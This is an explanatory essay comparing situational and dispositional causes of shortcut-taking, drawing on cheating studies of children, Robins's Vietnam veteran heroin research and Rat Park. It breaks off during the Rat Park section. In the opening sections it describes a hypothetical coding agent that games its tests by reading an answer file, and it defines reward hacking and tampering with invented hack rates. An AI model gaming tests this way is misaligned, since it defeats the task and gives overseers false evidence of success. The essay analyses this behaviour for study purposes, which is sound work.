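# Situation and disposition in taking available shortcuts: evidence from addiction research and from trained AI agents

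## What counts as a shortcut, and how situation and disposition are told apart

When a person takes an available drug, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system games the score that measures its work, the cause may be the situation, the disposition of the person or system, or a combination of the two. Psychologists have argued over such questions since the 1920s, and people who test AI systems now face a version of them.

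Suppose an American soldier in Vietnam in 1971 can buy strong heroin cheaply a short walk from his barracks. He is bored and sometimes frightened, other men in his unit smoke it, and he starts too. Or suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs on its own, is asked to write a function that passes a set of tests. It finds a file of expected answers in the project folder and writes a function that looks the answers up instead of computing them. An observer could blame the cheap heroin and the carelessly placed file, but could equally suspect that this soldier would have found a drug anywhere and that this model cheats on most tasks. Telling these explanations apart requires more than a single episode. We would need to know what other soldiers did in the same place and what this one did at home, and also what other models did when they had the same file and what this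 one did on other tasks.

### Terms

A *shortcut* is an available action that gives the reward or relief directly, without the activity the reward should depend on. For the coding agent, the meaning of "should" is clear because the designers wanted the score to depend on programming. Nobody set such a rule for heroin, so "should" is used more loosely there, based on the idea that pleasure and relief ordinarily come from things like food, company and safety.

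*Exposure* is contact with the drug or the shortcut, whether or not a lasting habit follows. *Dependence*, called "addiction" in older studies, is a lasting state in which use continues despite harm and is hard to stop. *Remission* is a period in which someone who was dependent no longer is, and *relapse* is the return of dependence. A soldier who smokes heroin twice and loses interest has been exposed but is not dependent, and a man in remission has not relapsed just by using once. Figures for use and dependence can therefore differ widely for the same group.

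*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure of success while defeating the purpose of the task, as the agent that copies from the answer file does. *Reward tampering* is the narrower case in which the agent alters the process that produces its reward or score, for example by rewriting the grading script so that every program passes. The *hack rate* is the share of runs in which an agent takes the shortcut. It is more like a rate of drug use than a rate of dependence, because a high hack rate does not show that the behaviour would persist under penalties or resist retraining.

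Rewards enter an agent's history through reinforcement learning. Developers have the model attempt a task many times, and a grader (a test script, another model or a person) gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds to an input, so that actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely and actions in low-scoring attempts become less likely. This repeats over many tasks. If copying the answer file gets the same reward as solving the problem, training reinforces copying just as much.

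The comparison with drugs is imperfect because exposure to shortcuts can usually alter a model only during training. Heroin acts on the user's brain at every dose, wherever he takes it, and repeated doses bring tolerance and withdrawal. But developers usually fix a model's parameters once training ends, so an agent that cheats after release receives no reward for it and carries no change into its next session.

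### Actor, situation and interaction

The psychologist Kurt Lewin wrote behaviour as a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), a formula around which Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, proposed to organise research on personality. Lewin's formula leaves the function open. The simplest way to fill it in is a sum:

behaviour of actor *m* in situation *s* = overall mean + actor effect of *m* + situation effect of *s* + interaction of *m* with *s* + chance

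Suppose two models, P and Q, each attempt a coding task and a quiz many times, and each task contains a shortcut. The hack rates below, in percent, are invented.

| | Coding task | Quiz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model Q | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 25 | 35 |

The overall mean is 35. Model P averages 50, so its actor effect is +15, and Model Q's is −15. The coding task averages 45, so its situation effect is +10, and the quiz's is −10. Adding the overall mean and the two relevant effects gives the exact value of every cell. For example, P on the coding task is 35 + 15 + 10 = 60. The interaction is zero because P cheats 30 points more than Q on both tasks, and both models cheat 20 points more on the coding task than on the quiz.

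Now change the four numbers.

| | Coding task | Quiz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Model Q | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Both models have the same average hack rate, and so do both tasks, so every actor effect and every situation effect is zero. Yet the rate is 60 percent in two cells and 10 percent in the other two, because P takes the shortcut more often in code and Q more often in quizzes. Each cell's 25-point difference from the mean is therefore entirely interaction. Someone who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the models are alike and that the task makes no difference.

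A *situational driver* is a feature of the surroundings that changes how often the actors there (people, animals or models) take shortcuts, and it appears in the sum as a situation effect. A *dispositional driver* is a lasting property of an actor that changes how often it takes shortcuts across many surroundings, and it appears as an actor effect. The *interaction* is the part due to the combination of a particular actor and a particular situation, rather than to either alone.

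Chance is the variation between repetitions with the same actor in the same situation, and it can be large. If a model's true hack rate is 35 percent and a tester runs it 20 times, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.35 × 0.65 / 20). With only one run for each combination of actor and situation, a tester cannot tell interaction from chance.

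The effects in the sum depend on which actors and situations are in the table. If the first table had a third task on which both models always cheated, the overall mean would rise from 35 to about 57, and the coding task's effect would drop from +10 to about −12, even though neither model had changed its behaviour on that task. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose removing a warning raises one model's cheating rate from 10 to 20 percent and another's from 50 to 69 percent. In percentage points, the second model's rate rose nearly twice as much, which counts as an interaction. In odds, the ratio of cheating runs to honest ones, both rose by a factor of about 2.25, and the interaction disappears.

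### Schoolchildren with a chance to cheat

In the second half of the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May planted answer files for children, as researchers later did for language models. John D. Rockefeller funded their project, the Character Education Inquiry, and its first volume, *Studies in Deceit*, came out in 1928. According to Fairchild's (2006) dissertation on the inquiry, Hartshorne and May put children in situations where they could cheat, lie or steal, apparently without detection, and recorded what they did. Some 10,865 pupils spent an average of four hours each on the tests. They came from 23 populations, including an orphanage, expensive private schools and crowded city schools.

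In one test, Hartshorne and May gave children 120 multiple-choice vocabulary questions. They collected the papers, recorded each child's answers exactly, and at a later session returned the unmarked originals with an answer key so the children could score their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In another test the child had to complete a puzzle with eyes shut, and for one wooden block puzzle the odds of succeeding three times in a row without peeping were 1 in 4,096. To test stealing, the examiner gave every pupil a box of puzzles that also held a dime, and numbered the boxes by seat. Hartshorne and May also tried giving neighbours slightly different test papers, so that a copier would copy wrong answers, but gave this up because they could not be sure who had copied. The final battery had 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in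 party games and one in homework, besides the tests of lying and stealing. They also required that a test not arouse the children's suspicions, which is now a concern in testing language models too.

Supervision was an obvious situational influence. Time magazine reported on an early trial in which May tested 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. While teachers watched closely, 3 percent cheated; when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, pupils passed notes. A figure for the whole class does not show whether the same children cheat each time, but Hartshorne and May's long battery of tests could. The correlations between cheating tests were low. A child who altered answers on the vocabulary test was only somewhat more likely than others to cheat in an athletic contest.

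Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not a unified trait, a view they called the doctrine of specificity. They held that a child's conduct was, in a phrase Fairchild quotes, "determined more by the circumstances that attend the situation" than by anything in the child. But the doctrine is not purely situational. Their list of what decides whether a child cheats includes what the child had already learned in similar situations and the child's awareness of what the act implied, both of which the child brings to a new situation. They also reported that deception ran in families about as strongly as eye colour, though this could reflect shared homes as well as shared genes.

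The sum makes clear what a low correlation can and cannot establish. Suppose the terms vary independently, and by the same amount in two tests. Then the correlation between the tests, across children, is

r = V(actor) / [V(actor) + V(interaction) + V(chance)]

where V stands for variance, the spread of each term. The situation effect is missing from the formula. An absent teacher who raises every child's cheating by the same amount leaves the ranking of the children untouched, and the correlation with it. So a low correlation is not evidence that situations have large effects on everyone. It shows that lasting differences between children are small compared with interaction and chance together. With variances of 2 for actors, 3 for interaction and 5 for chance, r is 0.20. With 2, 0 and 8 it is also 0.20, although now no child has any particular pattern and the tests are merely noisy. Only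 repeated observation of the same children in the same kinds of situation can separate the two cases.

### The dispute over persons and situations

Studies of whether people behave consistently across situations repeatedly found low correlations. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts that Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s, looking for consistent extraversion, and found an average correlation of about 0.14 between situations. Squaring that figure shows that any two situations shared, on average, about 2 percent of their variance.

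In *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel (1968) drew a general criticism from such results. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between a questionnaire measure of a trait and behaviour measured in some other way. If traits predicted so little, he argued, psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Many readers thought he wanted to abolish the study of personality, and psychologists spent much of the 1970s and early 1980s arguing over whether persons or situations explained more. Mischel later said that both sides were wrong to assume that the more the person mattered, the less the situation did.

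Some of the best-known evidence for the power of situations came from experiments on helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a 1969 experiment in which people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Seventy percent of those who were alone went to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. The situation had a very large effect, but each participant faced the emergency only once, so the experiment could not measure how consistently any of them behaved.

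Defenders of traits answered that correlations of this size are not negligible. Funder points out that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are about as large as the effects in some famous demonstrations of the power of situations, and allow correct yes-or-no predictions 65 to 70 percent of the time. Averaging a person's behaviour over many situations also gives a much steadier estimate of the actor effect. Few psychologists still hold that traits hardly exist, but Gilbert Harman and John Doris revived the view in philosophy, using the helping experiments to argue that most people lack virtues such as compassion. Doris distinguished *stability*, behaving alike in repeated situations of the same kind, from *consistency*, behaving alike across different kinds, and doubted only consistency. A model that takes the same shortcut in 19 runs out of 20 on one task is stable, but we would need to see its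 behaviour on other kinds of task to tell whether it is consistent.

Mischel's later work studied the interaction itself. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp, with an average of 167 hours of observation per child over six weeks. Observers recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when a peer teased or provoked the child, when a peer made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished the child. The researchers expressed each score relative to the norm for that situation, which removed the situation effects. They then split the occasions into two samples, plotted each child's profile across the five situations in each sample, and correlated the two profiles. This correlation doesn't depend on a profile's overall level, so it also excluded the actor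 effect. If only chance remained, the average correlation should have been about zero.

It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive when peers were friendly. Mischel and Shoda call these links between a situation and a child's behavior "if ... then" patterns. They are real examples of the pattern in the second invented table, though weaker and noisier.

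How much the if-then patterns show is still debatable. Mischel notes that the camp was a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, above all aggression. Funder cites a later analysis in which people's general dispositions had a stability of around 0.80 and their if-then patterns about 0.30. He also objects that explaining someone's dominance in business meetings by a tendency to dominate business meetings tells us little. It is equally uninformative to say that a model cheats on coding tasks because it is the sort of model that cheats on coding tasks. An if-then pattern becomes informative when it identifies the relevant feature of a situation, such as criticism from an adult or a test file the agent can edit, and then predicts behaviour in a new situation with the same feature.

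### Two simple views

Two views of shortcuts are common because they are simple. The first is that exposure creates the habit. On this view, heroin is so rewarding that most people who try it become dependent, and a model that has once gained from a loophole will keep looking for loopholes. The second is that only actors already inclined to take shortcuts will take them, and making a shortcut available just makes that inclination visible.

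A habit created by contact with a shortcut and an existing disposition to take it can look identical in a single set of measurements. Both predict large actor effects among those who have used the drug or found the loophole, and measurements taken at one time do not show where those effects came from. If contact creates the habit, the effect should appear after exposure in actors who were unremarkable before, and should follow them into new surroundings. If the kind of actor is decisive, differences that existed before exposure should predict who takes the shortcut, and making it easier to reach should add few takers.

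There is no good reason to assume in advance that drug use is explained by a special kind of person or by contact with the drug, and both explanations can fall short for the same group. The first is incomplete if a drug spreads widely among ordinary people in one place. Contact with the drug cannot fully explain their use either if most of those who became dependent there stop after leaving, as the sociologist Lee Robins found among soldiers back from Vietnam.

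## Heroin addiction among American soldiers in Vietnam and after their return

*Substance Abuse in the Theater*, a chapter of a US Army history of psychiatry in the Vietnam War, dates the heroin problem among American soldiers to early 1970, five years after ground troops arrived. Until then soldiers had mostly used alcohol and marijuana, with some barbiturates and amphetamines. Then Vietnamese dealers built an efficient heroin market, and heroin use spread through the lower ranks within months. A photograph from 1971 shows boys at the fence of a military hospital, waiting to trade heroin for goods such as cigarettes.

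That year, while the United States was withdrawing 200,000 troops, two congressmen returned from Vietnam claiming that 10 to 15 percent of servicemen were addicted. Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, describe the subsequent fear that addicted veterans would overwhelm the treatment system and pay for their heroin through crime. Clinicians had reason to expect poor outcomes, because in American follow-up studies more than 90 percent of treated heroin addicts relapsed within a year.

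### How Robins studied the returning soldiers

In June 1971 President Nixon created a drug abuse office and put Jerome Jaffe in charge. Jaffe proposed that the military test every serviceman's urine for opiates before he went home. A man who tested positive had to undergo detoxification, which delayed his return by about two weeks, but faced no other punishment. Jaffe wanted to get better figures on drug use and to give soldiers a reason to stop before they left. Because a heavy user who stopped in time would pass, the test results could understate drug use among soldiers.

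Jaffe commissioned Lee Robins to study the men after they returned home. From the roughly 14,000 Army enlisted men who returned in September 1971, she drew a random sample of the whole group and a sample of those who had tested positive. Hall and Weier put each sample at 450 men, while Robins's encyclopedia entry, *Vietnam: Follow-Up Study*, gives 500 selected for each, with some overlap. Interviewers reached 96 percent of the men, almost 900, 8 to 12 months after their return.

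Robins added the second sample because she expected serious heroin use after the war to be rare, and a random sample might contain too few cases to study. To estimate rates for all returning soldiers, she had to weight the drug-positive men down to their true share. By the three-year follow-up she had interviewed 571 men twice. Of these, 45 (8 percent) had been addicted at some time since coming home, but 38 of the 45 came from the drug-positive sample and only 7 from the 284 men in the random sample. Weighting lowered the rate to 2.8 percent.

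*Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam* (Robins, Helzer and colleagues, 1998, reprinted from a 1977 paper) describes the second interviews, held between October and December 1974. The researchers selected 617 of the original men, and the smaller sample left money for a comparison group of 284 civilians who had never served. Robins matched the civilians to the veterans on age, eligibility for military service, education and place of residence to tell whether the veterans' drug use was unusual for young men of their background.

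The men had reasons to lie about illegal drug use, so interviewers asked for a urine sample at the end of the first interview, and 92 percent gave one. Robins also compared the answers with Army records and found that 97 percent of the men whose records showed drug use had told the interviewer about it. Her team gave each interview a random number, sent it to another country for a second number, and kept the two lists in different countries so that nobody in either place could connect a name to an interview. These checks make widespread denial unlikely, but a urine test detects only recent use, so the account of the months between the Army records and the interview depends on what the men remembered and chose to tell.

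In the three-year analysis, Robins counted a heroin user as addicted if he met at least three of four criteria: he used narcotics more than once a week; he felt dependent on them; he had at least two of the classic withdrawal symptoms (chills, stomach cramps, insomnia and muscle pain) when he stopped; and the symptoms lasted more than two days.

### How many men used heroin, and how many were addicted

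Popular accounts often quote the results without saying which group a percentage refers to. The table combines Hall and Weier's figures with those from the three-year paper, which the blog post *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said* quotes at length.

| Group | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All enlisted men | Received an offer of heroin in Vietnam | 85% |
| All enlisted men | Used heroin in Vietnam | 34–35% |
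| All enlisted men | Became addicted in Vietnam | 19–20% |
| Men who used heroin in Vietnam | Became addicted there | 54% |
| All enlisted men | Used heroin in the first 8–12 months at home | 10% |
| All enlisted men | Were addicted again in that period | about 1% |
| Men addicted in Vietnam | Were addicted again in that period | about 5% |
| Men addicted in Vietnam | Used heroin again within three years | nearly half |
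| Men addicted in Vietnam | Relapsed to addiction at some time within three years | 12% |

The 1 percent and 5 percent figures are based on the same relapsed men, divided by different totals. If 20 of every 100 soldiers were addicted in Vietnam and one of those 20 was addicted again in the first year back, that is 1 percent of all soldiers and 5 percent of those who had been addicted. Stanton (1976), in *Drugs, Vietnam, and the Vietnam veteran*, wrote that 95 percent of the addicted men had not become re-addicted. The 12 percent figure covers three years, but even Robins's own encyclopedia entry gives it for the first year. Hall and Weier report that 5 percent of veterans were addicted at some point in the three years, which is hard to reconcile with Robins's weighted 2.8 percent.

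Many of the formerly addicted men stayed free of addiction even though they used heroin again. Nearly half used it again and 12 percent of all the formerly addicted men relapsed, so roughly three quarters of those who used it again avoided renewed addiction for the length of the study. About a quarter of the formerly addicted men used heroin regularly at some point after their return. Robins also asked former addicts who had taken no narcotics for two years whether they ever felt like taking them. A quarter said yes, and only 4 percent described a craving.

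Drafted soldiers had spent a year in Vietnam, where strong heroin was cheap and easy to get. By their second and third years at home, addiction was not significantly more common among them than among civilians who had qualified for the draft but never served.

More than half of the soldiers who tried heroin in Vietnam became addicted, well above the share that surveys find among users in the general population. Among those who used it at least five times, 73 percent became addicted. The idea that contact with heroin creates a habit fits what happened in Vietnam fairly well, but it fails for the period afterwards, because most of the addicted soldiers did not stay addicted after they returned home.

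### Price, purity and disapproval

Heroin in Vietnam was about 90 percent pure, and a day's supply cost about $6. A street bag in the United States was about 10 percent pure and cost $20. Purity affected how people took the drug. Of the soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam, 67 percent mostly smoked it in cigarettes, 24 percent sniffed it and only 9 percent injected it. Injection was the most efficient way to take the weaker American heroin, so a veteran who wanted the same effect as in Vietnam had to pay more and probably use a needle. Most of the men who used heroin more than five times after their return had tried injecting it, according to *Post-Vietnam heroin use and injection by returning US veterans* (2003), a reanalysis of data on 374 men who had used heroin in Vietnam.

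Most of the veterans, however, said heroin was easy to get where they lived. When Robins asked why they had not used it, they mainly cited fear of addiction, damage to their health and arrest, and the strong disapproval of family and friends. In Vietnam, a soldier's parents were thousands of miles away, and many of the men around him smoked heroin too.

Hall and Weier report that the veterans' use of cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates continued at similar rates after the war, so they had not lost interest in drugs generally. Cannabis was easy to find at home, and by the mid-1970s most young American adults had tried it. The men largely gave up heroin, the drug whose price and social standing had changed most.

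That comparison cannot separate the effect of price on heroin use from the effect of disapproval, because both changed when the soldiers came home, along with the danger, the boredom and the company they kept. A tester of coding agents can isolate the effect of access by making the answer file harder to reach while leaving the instructions unchanged.

Other groups of heroin users provide some evidence on the effect of supply alone. In Australia in the early 1990s, cheap, pure heroin that could be smoked spread from disadvantaged young people into the middle classes, and the epidemic ended with an abrupt shortage at the end of 2000. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis* (Maddux and Desmond, 1980) reviews a study of 40 people who had used heroin as adolescents and stopped. For 22 of them, the main reason seemed to be that heroin had become harder to get because the dealer was arrested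 or left town, or the user moved away. A researcher who studied addicts in Kentucky also attributed most of their abstinence to reduced availability, although the former users themselves talked about willpower and responsibility to their families. The veterans' stated reasons deserve the same caution, since people may not notice how much a price affects them.

The veterans' own opinion of heroin probably explains less about why they stayed off it at home than their families' opinion does. In 1974, 90 percent of veterans named heroin as the drug that did the most harm in Vietnam, and users and non-users agreed on this. Only 4 percent wanted to legalise narcotics or reduce the penalties. If the users already held this opinion in Vietnam, it did not stop them from taking heroin there, but they may have formed it later, in which case it could have helped keep them off the drug at home.

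### Alcohol in Vietnam and at home

Hall and Weier suggest that soldiers turned to heroin partly because alcohol was hard to get, since many were under 21 and the Army allowed enlisted men only beer. But *Substance Abuse in the Theater* reports that the government sold alcohol throughout the war, that a bottle of spirits could cost as little as a dollar at a military shop, and that the general age limit for buying spirits was 18. Some commanders barred men below the rank of sergeant from spirits, but those men could buy them from others and had almost unlimited beer. In a 1967 survey of 484 lower-ranking soldiers leaving Vietnam, nearly 95 percent had drunk alcohol there, and almost 55 percent had done so "fairly often" or "a great deal".

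The timing also counts against alcohol scarcity as a main cause. Heroin use rose sharply in early 1970, when the heroin supply changed, and nothing in the Army's history points to a new alcohol shortage that year.

Soldiers did, however, seem to substitute heroin and alcohol for each other. About one in four veterans had been heavy drinkers with symptoms before Vietnam, and about one in six were during their service. Heavy drinkers in Vietnam were less likely than others to use heroin, and heroin users tended to drink little. A companion encyclopedia entry, *Vietnam: Drug Use in*, notes that this reversed the usual pattern from before and after the war, when the men who drank were much more likely than abstainers to use illicit drugs. Stanton likewise thought that drugs in Vietnam served many of the purposes alcohol had served for soldiers in earlier wars.

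After the men came home, heavy drinking increased as heroin use fell. Three years later, alcohol abuse was a major problem for more than a third of the veterans, especially those who had used heroin in Vietnam. Some had been heavy drinkers before they served and apparently went back to alcohol once heroin became expensive. A low rate of heroin relapse is therefore a poor measure of how well these men recovered. Some of them seem to have remained inclined to take a shortcut, though which one they took changed with their surroundings.

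### Combat stress and the loss of familiar cues

After allowing for the men's histories before service, Robins found that heroin use did not rise with the amount of combat a man had seen. This finding and the soldiers' own accounts are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers took heroin to endure the war and stopped when the war was over for them. They generally used heroin behind the lines or on leave rather than in the field, and they said they took it to get high and to cope with boredom, homesickness and bad sleep. Dealers and comrades often offered it soon after a man arrived.

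This is good evidence that differences in combat do not explain which soldiers used heroin. It is weaker evidence about the strain of being in Vietnam at all, because every man in the sample had spent time there. Boredom and homesickness were part of that shared situation. If a hardship raised everyone's use equally, comparing soldiers would not reveal its effect, just as comparing students in the cheating tests would not reveal the effect of the teacher's absence.

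The finding also does not apply to every war. Cesur, Sabia and Bradford (2019) used differences in overseas assignments after the September 11, 2001 attacks as a natural experiment, and found that combat service substantially increased prescription painkiller abuse and heroin use among active-duty servicemen. Troops in Afghanistan and Iraq were exposed to cheap opium, trauma and chronic pain from injuries, so some of the effect may have come from pain rather than fear.

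The other explanation is that veterans had left behind the cues associated with their drug use. Abraham Wikler, who studied relapse in addicts, had proposed that places and objects associated with past drug use can bring back feelings of withdrawal and a desire for the drug. A veteran in Ohio no longer saw the barracks, the dealers or the friends he had smoked heroin with, whereas an addict discharged from an American hospital usually went back to the streets where he had bought the drug.

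Robins replied that the men's low relapse rate could not be due to abstinence, because half of those addicted in Vietnam used narcotics again at home. This counts against the simple version of the cue theory, in which men recover because nothing reminds them of heroin. Taking the drug is a very strong reminder, yet most of those who took it did not relapse. Missing cues could still explain why the other half did not use narcotics again, and why so few former addicts reported cravings. They might also have helped those who did use again avoid relapse, since weaker heroin, taken at home in different company, would bring back only part of the old experience.

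The loss of wartime surroundings alone does not easily explain the continued use of amphetamines and barbiturates, because men had used those drugs in the same barracks as heroin. This does not rule out the explanation, since some of them had also taken those drugs at home before the war and would have returned to old cues. Maddux and Desmond report that Robins considered environmental change the main factor in the veterans' abstinence. Her evidence supports that broad conclusion much better than it supports any single feature of the environment.

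### Which soldiers used heroin

The change of surroundings can explain why the rates fell, but not why 85 percent of soldiers were offered heroin and only 35 percent used it. The men most likely to become addicted in Vietnam had used opiates, usually codeine cough syrup, before they served. Opiate use was most common among soldiers who grew up in large cities, had less schooling and came from families with histories of drug use, crime and delinquency.

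Robins found it hard to predict from such facts who would be addicted after the war. Four scales, covering each man's earlier drug use, misconduct, parents and demographic background, together explained only 6 percent of the variance. She then divided the path to addiction at home into three steps. Thirty-five percent of all the men used heroin in Vietnam, 28 percent of those users continued at home, and 28 percent of those who continued became addicted there. Multiplying the three gives 2.7 percent of all soldiers, close to her direct estimate of 2.8. Earlier drug use had a different relation to each step:

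| Drug use before service | Used heroin in Vietnam | Of those users, used it again at home | Of those who used again, became addicted at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Marijuana only | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Amphetamines, barbiturates or narcotics | 64% | 39% | 30% |

The first two columns rise steadily, but in the last column the men with the most serious drug histories did better than those who had used only marijuana. Robins also scored the men's misconduct before service, based on arrests, truancy, fighting, early drunkenness and trouble at school. Higher scores predicted heroin use in Vietnam, which rose from 14 percent of the men with the lowest scores to 65 percent of those with the highest. But among men who used heroin again at home, about a quarter of the highest scorers became addicted, close to the average for the whole group. Earlier drug use and misconduct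 therefore helped predict who would take heroin, but were little help in predicting which of the men who went back to it would become addicted again.

Hall and Weier appear to say the opposite. In their summary, the men who became re-addicted had used opiates and other illicit drugs before Vietnam and had injected heroin there. But they are comparing the re-addicted men with all veterans, while the last column above covers only men who had already gone back to heroin. Of 1,000 returning soldiers, about 250 would have used amphetamines, barbiturates or narcotics before service, and the rates in the table imply that about 62 of those 250 used heroin again at home. About 98 of the full 1,000 would have used it again, so men with serious drug histories made up roughly 64 percent of that group. They also made up 73 percent of the men who became addicted at home. Most re-addicted veterans therefore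 had a history of drug use, but so did most of the veterans who used heroin again without becoming addicted.

The reanalysis of 374 heroin users shows a similar narrowing of the predictors for injection. Among all the users, the predictors of injecting after returning home included misconduct before and during service, opiate use before service and serious heroin use in Vietnam. Among those who went back to heroin, only two factors significantly raised the probability of injecting: living on the east or west coast, and having used illegal drugs other than opiates before service. A history of drug use therefore still helped to predict how a man took heroin once he had returned to it.

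Family background was also associated with whether men who used heroin again at home became addicted. Robins recorded three kinds of parental problems: a broken home, arrests, and drug use or heavy drinking. Among men whose parents had none of these problems, 14 percent became addicted, compared with 59 percent of those whose parents had two or three. The difference could reflect genes, upbringing or the state of the home to which a man returned, and the study could not separate these explanations. The comparison is also based on 144 men, and some subgroups were very small.

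The demographic results surprised Robins. Young Black soldiers from inner cities were more likely than others to use heroin in Vietnam and to continue at home. Yet among the men who continued, older white men from outside the central cities were the most likely to become addicted. Robins used a scale that gave young Black men from inner cities the highest score. Among heroin users in Vietnam, the share who became addicted rose from 35 percent at the lowest score to 60 percent at the highest. Among those who used it after returning home, the share fell from 30 percent at the second-lowest score to 22 percent at the highest. It was 77 percent at the lowest score, but that group contained only nine men.

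Robins explained this apparent interaction between person and place by selection. Where heroin is common and friends use it, people try it out of curiosity or for company, and many of them have no strong desire for it. A man in a small town had to search for heroin and defy everyone he knew, so he probably wanted it badly. She compared this with drinking in the American Bible Belt, where few people drink but many of the drinkers become alcoholics. If she was right, fewer people take a shortcut when it is hard to reach, but those who do have, on average, a stronger disposition to take it. Measuring only those people would then make disposition look more important than it is for everyone else.

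Selection also affects estimates of the harm heroin did, because much of the difference in how heroin users fared came from the kind of men who chose the drug. After adjusting for a scale of troubles that predated Vietnam, Robins and colleagues found that regular heroin users still had 0.9 more later social problems, out of a possible seven, than expected. The excess was 1.3 for regular amphetamine users and 1.1 for regular barbiturate users.

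### Veterans who entered treatment

Treatment cannot account for most of the veterans' recoveries, because few of the men received any after they came home. The brief detoxification before departure is also an unlikely cause, since American hospitals had detoxified addicts for decades and most of their patients relapsed. Points, a blog on the history of drugs, nonetheless attributes the low relapse rate to a combination of early intervention, treatment on demand, methadone, peer support, medical care and a change of environment. The change of environment does fit Robins's evidence.

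Two thirds of the veterans who entered treatment relapsed, compared with 12 percent of all the men who had been addicted in Vietnam. Hall and Weier note that the treated veterans' relapse rate matched that of patients at the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, who had shaped the view that heroin addiction was close to permanent. In one follow-up of 1,881 people discharged from Lexington, 90 percent became re-addicted within one to four years.

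Men who can stop on their own have little reason to seek help, so clinics see mainly those who have tried and failed. Treatment therefore did not necessarily make the veterans worse. *Lessons on Heroin Abuse From Treating Users in Vietnam* describes similar selection during the war, when two psychiatric workers and a chaplain set up a voluntary three-week programme in their unit for psychologically stable heroin users. The stable users could do their jobs and stayed away. Most of those who came were under pressure, such as the threat of prosecution, and had apparently been seriously disturbed before they used heroin.

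Where a man became addicted seems to have made little difference once he was in treatment. *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans* compares addicted veterans who served in Vietnam with others who served elsewhere, and reports that the two groups followed a similar course over five years. Only one of the Vietnam veterans gave the war as a reason for continuing to use narcotics.

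The soldiers as a group differed from ordinary heroin patients in ways that favoured recovery. Maddux and Desmond followed 248 patients from San Antonio who had become addicted in their home surroundings, injected the drug and had used opioids for a median of eight years when the study began. By 1979, 22 percent had been abstinent for at least the past three years. Of 281 soldiers who considered themselves addicted in Vietnam, 39 percent reported no narcotic use in their first three years home. Most of the soldiers had smoked heroin for less than a year and then left the place where they learned to use it. The San Antonio patients had longer habits and familiar dealers nearby, so the change of surroundings alone cannot explain the gap between the two groups.

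## Rat Park, the attempts to repeat it, and what rats choose when they have alternatives

When American soldiers left Vietnam, the price of heroin, the people around them and their daily lives all changed at once, so Robins could not tell how much each change mattered. With rats, an experimenter can change the surroundings and keep the drug the same. The psychologist Bruce Alexander ran the best-known experiments of this kind with Robert Coambs, Patricia Hadaway and Barry Beyerstein at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia in the late 1970s. They housed a colony of rats in a large enclosure called Rat Park and compared the colony's morphine drinking with that of rats living alone in ordinary laboratory cages.

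Beginning in the 1960s, researchers implanted tubes in the veins of rats and monkeys so that the animals could inject themselves with a drug by pressing a lever. Many pressed often enough to take large amounts. *Adult, Infant, and Animal Addiction* (Peele, 1985), a chapter that Alexander and others co-wrote, quotes the pharmacologist Avram Goldstein, who concluded from this work that an animal needed only a supply of the drug and the opportunity to use it to become addicted, and that the only other thing a human needed was willingness.

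Alexander had trained under Harry Harlow, who studied the effects of raising monkeys in isolation. He came to study addiction by accident, after his new university assigned him a course on social issues. *The Cage of Modernity* (Gibson, 2026), a history of the experiments, recounts that a student interrupted his lecture on addiction to ask whether he had heard about the rats. Alexander came to think that the lever experiments showed little about drugs in general, because the animals lived alone and had almost nothing else to do.

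### The three main experiments

Rat Park was an open-topped plywood box with a floor area of 8.8 square metres, about 200 times that of a standard cage. It usually housed 16 to 20 rats of both sexes, with wood shavings on the floor and boxes and empty cans for hiding and nesting. The caged rats lived behind sheet-metal walls and could not see their neighbours.

The researchers measured how much each caged rat drank by weighing its two bottles every day and subtracting the average loss from bottles on empty cages. In the colony, a rat had to enter a transparent tunnel just wide enough for one animal to get a drink. The tunnel had two shallow wells at the far end, one for each fluid. A rat broke a light beam when it put its head into a well, and a machine released another drop when it pulled back. A video camera recorded the dye mark on the rat's back and the number of drops.

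The first experiment, published in 1978, began with ten caged rats and 22 in Rat Park. Gage and Sumnall describe its main stages in *Rat Park*. For 57 days the rats had only morphine solution to drink, except on four days when they could choose water instead. They then went through eight three-day cycles, with nothing to drink on the first day, only morphine on the second and only water on the third. The cycles were meant to teach the rats that morphine relieves withdrawal. On choice days during this period, the caged rats took about eight times as much morphine as the Rat Park rats. The caged rats' intake rose from one choice day to the next, while the Rat Park rats' intake fell slightly.

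During the 57 days, the colony rats had taken more morphine on average than the caged rats, 18.6 milligrams per rat against 13.3, so lower exposure does not explain why they later drank less. But the groups were very small. The caged females, who drank the most, were down to two rats after deaths.

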